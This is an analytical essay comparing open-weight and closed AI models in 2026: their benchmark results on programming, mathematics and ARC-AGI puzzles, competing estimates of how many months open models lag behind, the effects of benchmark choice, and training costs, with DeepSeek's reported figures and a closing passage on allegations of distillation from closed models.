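PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified probably measure somewhat different skills. Fixing a reported problem, as in SWE-Bench Verified, usually means finding the right place in existing code and making a fairly small change. Rewriting a whole tool, as in PortBench, takes longer, and an early misunderstanding can spoil everything built on it. PortBench's tasks are both less familiar and longer, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which difference hurts the open models more. Testing the models on new, unpublished bug reports similar to those in SWE-Bench Verified would separate the two explanations.

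Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The gap in programming has also lasted longer than the one in contest mathematics. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, they were furthest behind in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking was about ten points behind Claude Opus 4 in November 2025 (56.2% to 66.7%), and GLM-5.2 was about twelve points behind Opus 4.8 in July 2026. Between those tests, the open models improved by 19 points and the closed ones by about as much.

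### Abstract reasoning

The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that need almost no knowledge. In the first two versions, the model gets a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had members of the public try the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, according to the technical report on the foundation's previous competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

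The foundation publishes some puzzles for practice but reports leading scores only on two hidden sets. The private set should be free from leaks. The semi-private set is less secure because testers have to send its puzzles to the companies that serve closed models, and a developer could in principle keep a copy. Testers can avoid this risk with open-weight models by running them on their own machines. The same applies to PortBench. These results show no sign that any developer has exploited such access, but doing so would make the closed models look better.

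On the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, CAISI measured 46% for V4 Pro, 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. These differences are much larger than in mathematics or science, but they may not have lasted. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives 61.4% for another V4 model, which DeepSeek released at the end of July. CAISI and ARC Prize combine the scores for individual puzzles differently, so a difference of a point or two means little. Still, an open model had roughly reached the level of Opus 4.6, which was then about six months old.

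ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Closed models at first scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. One common failure was to notice what an action did but get the rules of the game wrong.

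Much of the later improvement came from the agent software, the program that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and controls what information it retains. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available between turns, and the other condensed long histories instead of losing them. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the newer model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With software that preserved its reasoning using OpenAI's own method, it scored 99.9%, and the test cost less to run.

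ARC Prize's page for V4 Flash lists no ARC-AGI-3 score. The best evidence on open models comes from the foundation's Kaggle competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 with a small open model that played each game by writing and running Python code.

Frieder (2026) describes a later system in more detail in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. For the grid puzzles, several agents separately write and test programs that might carry out the hidden rule, and another stage inspects and revises their answers. For the games, an agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea, then records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. The files remain available after the earlier text no longer fits in the model's context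 window.

To make the model fit on modest hardware, Frieder removed some of its expert blocks and stored the rest at three bits per weight. At three bits, all 176 billion weights would take up 66 gigabytes, compared with 352 at the more usual sixteen. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores come from the public leaderboards, which entrants can see during the contest, so picking the best of several submissions may have raised them slightly.

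ARC Prize released the final results on 4 December, and they are similar. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% the year before, and 72.56% in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. All the winning systems are open source and run offline.

These results are not enough to conclude that open models now beat GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, because the systems were built for one kind of puzzle, as ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* points out about Kaggle entries in general, while ARC Prize tested Astra with general software. A fair comparison would put Astra in Frieder's system, or Qwen in ARC Prize's standard one. The competition does show that people can get high scores from open weights if they work enough on the surrounding software. Open weights make that work easier because the user can save and reuse the model's full reasoning, whereas users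 of Astra depend on OpenAI to preserve it.

### How DeepSeek V4 Pro came out both two and eight months behind

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own scores put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek itself had estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models, so it disagreed with CAISI by less than CAISI's interpretation of its scores suggests.

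The choice of tests probably explains most of the discrepancy, because CAISI's own results can support either conclusion depending on which tests are counted. V4 Pro roughly matches Opus 4.6 on the five tests of mathematics and science, scoring between one point lower and five points higher. It trails on the other four, by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, 14 on a hacking test, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI specifically notes that the last three are missing from DeepSeek's report.

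The comparison with GPT-5 depends just as heavily on the mix. GPT-5 and V4 Pro have four tests in common across CAISI's December and May tables, and V4 Pro is ahead on all of them:

| Test | GPT-5 (December 2025) | V4 Pro (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 97 |

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, so these differences are only approximate. If they are roughly right, V4 Pro must have only matched GPT-5 overall because it did worse on other tests. CAISI's overall estimate weights five subjects equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine in the May table, so it strongly influenced the result, perhaps as much as the three mathematics contests combined. CAISI's choice is defensible, and so is DeepSeek's, but the two-month figure matters more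 to a user who mainly wants help with mathematics, and the eight-month figure matters more to one who wants an agent to do long programming jobs.

Training on test-like material could also explain V4 Pro's weakness on the private test, PortBench. If DeepSeek had gained a lot from leaked questions, V4 Pro should do well on public tests but fall behind on PortBench, relative to a model that hadn't had the same help. GPT-5.4 mini is a reasonable comparison. The two models are within a point of each other on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, and V4 Pro leads by three to seven points on GPQA and the mathematics contests. It still leads by three points on PortBench, so its weakness there looks normal for a model at that level. This doesn't rule out leaks, since OpenAI's model may have benefited from them too and PortBench's margin of error is about five points, but it gives no reason to think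 that DeepSeek benefited more than its rivals.

Token budgets could matter for the programming and hacking tests, where CAISI limited how much text an agent could use. It counted every token the model wrote in full, every new token it read at 23%, and all the tokens it read, including repeats, at 2%. Repeats add up because an agent usually rereads the whole conversation at each step. For example, an agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and reads 20 million in total, including repeats, has a weighted count of 300,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 792,000. That is within the limit of one million for PortBench but over the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A model that reasons at greater length reaches the limit sooner and may fail a task it would eventually have solved.

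Limited evidence suggests that this was not the main problem. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025. It expected, based on a preliminary analysis, that larger budgets would not have helped them much, except possibly Qwen2.5-72B. But those models are much older than V4 Pro, and newer ones may make better use of extra time.

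Agent software probably had a larger effect. CAISI ran every model in the same simple loop of reasoning, using a tool and reading the result, which may suit some models better than others. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-Bench Verified, and CAISI later measured 25.4%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the effect can be just as large for a closed model.

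Budgets and agent software may explain some of the gap on PortBench and the hacking test. They can't easily explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, where the model only has to solve a puzzle and V4 Pro ran at its highest reasoning level. CAISI tested only the spring version of V4 Pro, so its results may not apply to the official release in August.

### CAISI's neutrality and other evaluators

CAISI has reason to favour American models, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI announced its DeepSeek results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

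The testing looks fairer than the announcement. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it evaluated V4 Pro, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. It used the settings that DeepSeek and Z.ai recommended, and the special mathematics prompt raised GLM-5.2's scores. To check its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA and Z.ai's results on GPQA and the 2026 AIME.

Some of CAISI's results also count against American models. In November 2025, it tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking against gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and Kimi K2 Thinking won on seven of eight tests. CAISI mainly compares countries, which matches the comparison between open and closed models only because the strongest American models it tested are closed.

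CAISI's evaluations could still be biased. Choosing tests in advance prevents an evaluator from picking them by their results, but CAISI could have guessed which kinds of task Chinese models would do badly on. The list of tests has also changed. ARC-AGI-2 counted towards V4 Pro's overall result in May but is missing from the July report on GLM-5.2. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, the test that produces the largest gap in programming, because keeping it private is the only way to keep it out of training data. Readers therefore have to trust CAISI about its quality. More independent evaluators with private tests of their own would help.

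The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also a government evaluator, broadly agrees with CAISI, although the comparison covers only hacking. Import AI (2026) reports that AISI found open models behind, and further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks, which fits the explanation that open models have particular trouble with long jobs. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, suspects that open models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but his suggestion fits the PortBench results. In July, AISI and CAISI also assessed Kimi K3 together, again only on hacking. Britain is a close ally of the United States, so AISI's agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement from a country with no stake in the contest.

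Artificial Analysis, a private company, finds a smaller gap. In October, its Intelligence Index put Kimi K3.1 Pro above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). This is consistent with CAISI's results, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months after the GLM-5.2 report and is considerably stronger. The two evaluators also use different mixes of tests, and V4 Pro's results show how far that alone can move a model up or down.

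## How many months open models trail closed ones

The lag expresses the gap between open and closed models in time instead of points, which makes it easy to understand and quote. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from how people measure it.

### Counting the days

Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded its score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 points on 1 September, so on 3 December the lag was 93 days. The 368 points scored by the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, don't affect the lag.

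The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later, in December, neither score had changed, but the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag of open models as a group grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. If a new open leader arrived every three months, the average lag over a year would be about a month and a half longer than the lag on release days. Lambert has noticed that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap is smaller than ever, and this talk comes when the lag is shortest.

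The lag also depends on which release date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available on Moonshot's own service since 23 October, which would make its lag 52 days. That date is the relevant one for people who rent the model, but anyone who wanted to run it privately had to wait for the weights.

Because the closed record rises in jumps, a small difference in score can make a large difference in lag. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its lag on 3 December was 177 days because Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June. If Ergo had scored just above the closed record as of late August, its lag would have been 93 days.

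### Putting models on one scale

A lag only makes sense if the models' scores are comparable, and testers have rarely given a 2024 model and a 2026 model the same tests. Most of the indices deal with this using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

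Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. A program fits θ and δ to the record of which models solved which tasks. Models that took both older and newer tests link the two, so the program can estimate all abilities on one scale.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When you divide one model's odds by another's, δ cancels out, so the formula assumes that a stronger model multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

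CAISI reports θ on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes this as a tenfold rise in probability, which can't be right, because a model that solves a task half the time can't become ten times as likely to solve it.) CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the factor could plausibly be between 11 and 18.

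The two models' overall test scores can imply a much smaller gap in odds than a factor of 14. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, which implies odds that differ by a factor of about four. Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that V4 Pro solves 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, so that it scores 50% overall. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the time and score about 69%. The odds implied by the overall scores would then differ by a factor of about two, because the models' success rates differ less on tasks that are very easy or very hard for both.

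The statistical model's main weakness is that it gives each AI system a single ability score. V4 Pro's performance is uneven across subjects, so its score depends heavily on how CAISI weighted them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same idea but estimates the difficulty of each benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the approach in detail. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index behind Raschka's figures is also an item response estimate, which is why it can cover several years of changing tests.

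### Why Epoch AI found four months and CAISI found eight

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded down to three in its headline. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months for the year so far. CAISI published its estimate of eight months for V4 Pro that same month.

One reason for the difference is that Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better, because its scores are uncertain. For the 2026 estimate, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model had caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

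Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the measured lag can depend on whether insignificant score differences count. When Llama came out in July 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the closed record. Epoch AI's October 2025 data gave Llama 128.05 points and Claude 130.00, a difference too small to be significant, so Epoch counted the gap as closed. Llama also scored slightly below GPT-4o (128.42), which had come out 71 days earlier. Raschka, who uses a different index and makes no allowance for uncertainty, gives Llama a lag of exactly 71 days.

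Another reason may be which closed model each estimate counts from. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, between GPT-5 at 150.0, which came out more than eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, which came out five months earlier. Someone could accurately say that Kimi K2.6 matched an eight-month-old model or that it had yet to reach a five-month-old one. CAISI described V4 Pro the first way when it said the model resembled GPT-5, while Raschka's rule counts from the first closed model to do at least as well. It is hard to say how much of CAISI's eight months this explains, because CAISI also fitted trend lines to American and Chinese models and found them about eight months apart.

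Epoch AI's figures can also support an estimate close to CAISI's. The best closed model led the best open one by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same data therefore give a lag of four, six or about eight months, depending on how the analyst converts points into time.

Mozilla used METR's measurements of task length instead of benchmark scores. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so open models trailed by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction,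 so the result supports Epoch AI's figure of four months but doesn't strongly confirm it.

### Public tests, private tests and the mix of subjects

Open models are further behind on tests whose questions are private. An analysis of 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026 measured how long after a closed model passed a score threshold an open model passed the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and about eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. This could explain much of the difference between Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates, since V4 Pro did badly on CAISI's private and semi-private tests. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

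The usual explanation is that open developers train harder on material that resembles public tests. If so, the private figure is a better guide to unfamiliar work. But it may be somewhat too long for other reasons:

- Testers often avoid sending private questions to a Chinese developer's own service. They use other hosts instead, and those hosts' copies of the model may work slightly worse.
- Some closed developers have seen material from the private tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the semi-private ARC puzzles pass through closed developers' servers.
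- Testers generally run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold by luck.
- The private benchmarks also cover different subjects. All three of the tests classed as reasoning, for example, were private.

The lag varies widely by subject. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) calculated an average lag of just under five months across 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, but in coding the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. In hacking, AISI estimated four to seven months in July, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put it at six to seven in October. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects to treating the gap as a single number because that number doesn't show which abilities it covers.

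Artificial Analysis has since changed the mix of tests in its main index. In September, it gave more weight to held-out tests to discourage gaming, and dropped GPQA Diamond because the leading models were already scoring close to the maximum (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 followed on 27 October and was the first in which private datasets made up most of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

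If open models do worse on private tests, a change like this can lengthen the measured lag without any model getting better or worse. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used version 4.1 and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. That lag would not be comparable with one calculated from version 5.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
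|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average since January 2023, across many benchmarks | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models on each day of 2026 so far | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models, with five subjects weighted equally | 8 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | First open and closed models to pass each threshold | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |
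| Dborin, June 2026 | Average over 18 measures | Just under 5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to match it | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Whether open models are catching up

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each era of language models. They define three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, which began with a preview of o1 in September 2024, this took 8.5 months, until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

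That trend rests on three points and some debatable choices. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests for the agentic era, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell by about 30% instead of half. The 8.5-month figure is also debatable. Raschka's index puts the original R1 level with a closed model released 130 days earlier, which matches the release date of the o1 preview. If open models caught up with o1 in a little over four months, they have not become faster at catching up since.

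Dborin shows that a trend in the lag can easily mislead. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But the average lag across all 18 measures barely changed, because a large decrease in coding offset moderate increases in most other areas. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days, though on a different Artificial Analysis index.

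Mozilla's fit has the same problem. In it, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla's data give little reason to expect the rates to hold that long.

Other evidence up to the spring of 2026 suggests that the gap was stable or growing. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from 3.5 months to four, but Epoch had changed its method, and the first estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards on both public and private tests.

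Kimi K3 changed estimates of the lag in July, but they varied widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences. It also scored higher than Fable 5 overall in Cloutier and colleagues' composite, so by that measure there was no lag left. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce headlined its article *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Raschka's index put Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six, partly because its benchmark scores seemed better than its practical performance.

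Cloutier and colleagues share some of that doubt about their own result. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, largely because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work, and partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. One research firm's preference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the longer lags on private tests.

On Raschka's index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This suggests that the best open models have been catching up recently, but it doesn't establish a long decline in the lag, because Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024.

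Even a constant lag in months could hide a widening difference in ability if closed models are improving faster than before. Mowshowitz argues that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, but that each month now brings more progress. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. However, Mozilla found that the gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index had narrowed to five points on 1 September, from an average of eight earlier in the year.

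### Models that laboratories have not released

All of these estimates count from the closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. Ergo matched Fable 5 about 175 days after Fable 5's release, which on that assumption was about 289 days, or nine and a half months, after the training finished.

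Open developers also need time between training and release, and a fair comparison should subtract it. If Amazon had finished Ergo two months before publishing the weights, the gap between the finished models would have been about seven and a half months. Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that American laboratories spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai do, which would make open models appear to catch up faster. They reply that such delays are not new, and that the delay before Fable 5 was shorter than the one before GPT-4. This answers the objection to their trend, but not to the size of the lag.

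The delay makes no difference to a customer choosing between available models. It matters more for questions about what AI can do at all, such as how long governments have before anyone can download an ability that already exists inside a laboratory. Their warning time would be longer than the published lags if they learned of the ability when training ended, but they often learn of it only when the developer announces the model.

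## What the models cost to train and to run

An open-weight developer can get within several months of the closed frontier while spending much less. DeepSeek, the usual example, put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million and the extra cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at about $294,000. Both figures are probably right, but they cover only the rent of the chips during the final training runs.

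### What DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek calculated its costs by multiplying GPU hours (one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. The hours for V3 come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and those for R1 from *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
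| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the supervised examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training R1-Zero, for instance, took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. The last three rows add up to $294,000, but that is the full cost of R1 only for someone who already has V3's base model. Renting chips for the whole sequence, including the base model, comes to about $5.9 million.

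DeepSeek warned that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also omits salaries and the cost of collecting the data, and it counts the chips only for the hours they spent on this run, although DeepSeek needed the whole cluster before and after. DeepSeek never had to roll the V3 run back to an earlier state, so any failures would be among the excluded experiments. R1's total leaves out preparatory trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. Post-training V3 was cheap partly because DeepSeek distilled reasoning into V3 from an early R1-series model, and the cost of making that model is presumably missing too.

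The unreported costs are probably larger than the reported ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Renting those for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, and the V3 run used only 16% of that time. Outsiders don't know how DeepSeek used the rest, but according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), experiments account for most of what AI companies spend on computing, and Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

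### Whether the hours are plausible

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how each weight should change. For V3, C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

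Dividing the total number of operations by the pretraining hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of an H800's rated speed with sixteen-bit numbers, and a sixth of its rated speed with the eight-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Large training runs often reach similar speeds, so the reported hours are believable.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with general formulas for training cost, and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million GPU hours. It put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. It concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the known scaling laws.

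Most of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. If all 671 billion of V3's parameters had been active for every token, the same training would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic. Other developers report similar costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million hours on H100 chips for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million hours on newer H200 chips for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active. It also lists a cost of $530,000 for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1, which is more than DeepSeek spent on that stage for R1 but still small compared with the cost of a base model.

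DeepSeek did not choose the cheapest possible training, either. The Chinchilla rule, from 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best model for a given amount of training compute. V3 had 400 per active parameter, and Epoch AI has found that recent open models typically exceed the rule by about this much. Training a small model for longer costs extra once, but it makes every later token cheaper to generate. (The rule predates most large mixture-of-experts models, and if you count all 671 billion parameters, V3 is close to it.)

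### What closed developers spend

Closed developers usually keep their training compute secret, so comparisons depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, including those for its base model, and that training o1 took ten times as many, 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate" and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

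Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month after R1, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (quoted in Willison, 2025). If "a few tens" means $30 million, Sonnet cost about five times as much as V3 and R1 together. This ratio is very rough because Anthropic may not have counted the same things as DeepSeek, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold saving that a comparison with the $294,000 figure would suggest.

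In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stated that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this limit includes post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits fast progress in algorithms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing goes into Claude, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

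At least one outside estimate was too high. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had guessed Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks it used about half as many chips as that guess implied. He also notes that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Claude Fable 5, to be above 10²⁶ operations.

Most Claude models of 2026 therefore used at most about 30 times as much training compute as V3. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably also falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With 104 billion active parameters, it would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than ten times as many as V3. We can infer little about OpenAI or Google from these figures, because McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

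The companies differ more in their total budgets than in what they spend on a single training run. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. That money also pays for serving customers and for the experiments developers use to find ways to make the next run cheaper.

Training compute is also a poor guide to ability. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning presumably accounts for much of the difference. Similarly, the training that turned the base model into R1 added only about 5% to the base model's cost.

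### How much of the saving is due to timing

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year because better algorithms and data reduce the computing required. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates this reduction at about sixfold a year. A developer that trains a comparable model later therefore needs less computing than its rivals did, even if it is no better at training models.

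V3 came out about seven and a half months after GPT-4o, the presumed base of o1. If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of 6^(7.5/12), or about three, in that time. Timing would then explain a factor of about three in the tenfold gap between o1 and R1, leaving a factor of about 3.3 for everything else.

Other estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, is between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

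| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over 7.5 months | What is left of a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.0× | 5.0× |
| 6× | 3.1× | 3.3× |
| 16× | 5.7× | 1.8× |
| 60× | 12.9× | nothing |

MIRI's estimate suits this question in one way, because it measures how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

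Researchers probably calculate the yearly efficiency gain partly from models like DeepSeek's, so the gain can't fully explain why DeepSeek was efficient. Timing probably accounts for a good part of the apparent advantage, perhaps most of it, but the o1 figure is too uncertain to say more.

Epoch AI also suspects that most of the yearly gain comes from better training data, with new algorithms contributing less. One way to get better data is to have a stronger model write it.

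### Distillation from closed models

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but says the companies evaded its restrictions on who may use Claude and broke terms that forbid training a competing model on Claude's answers.

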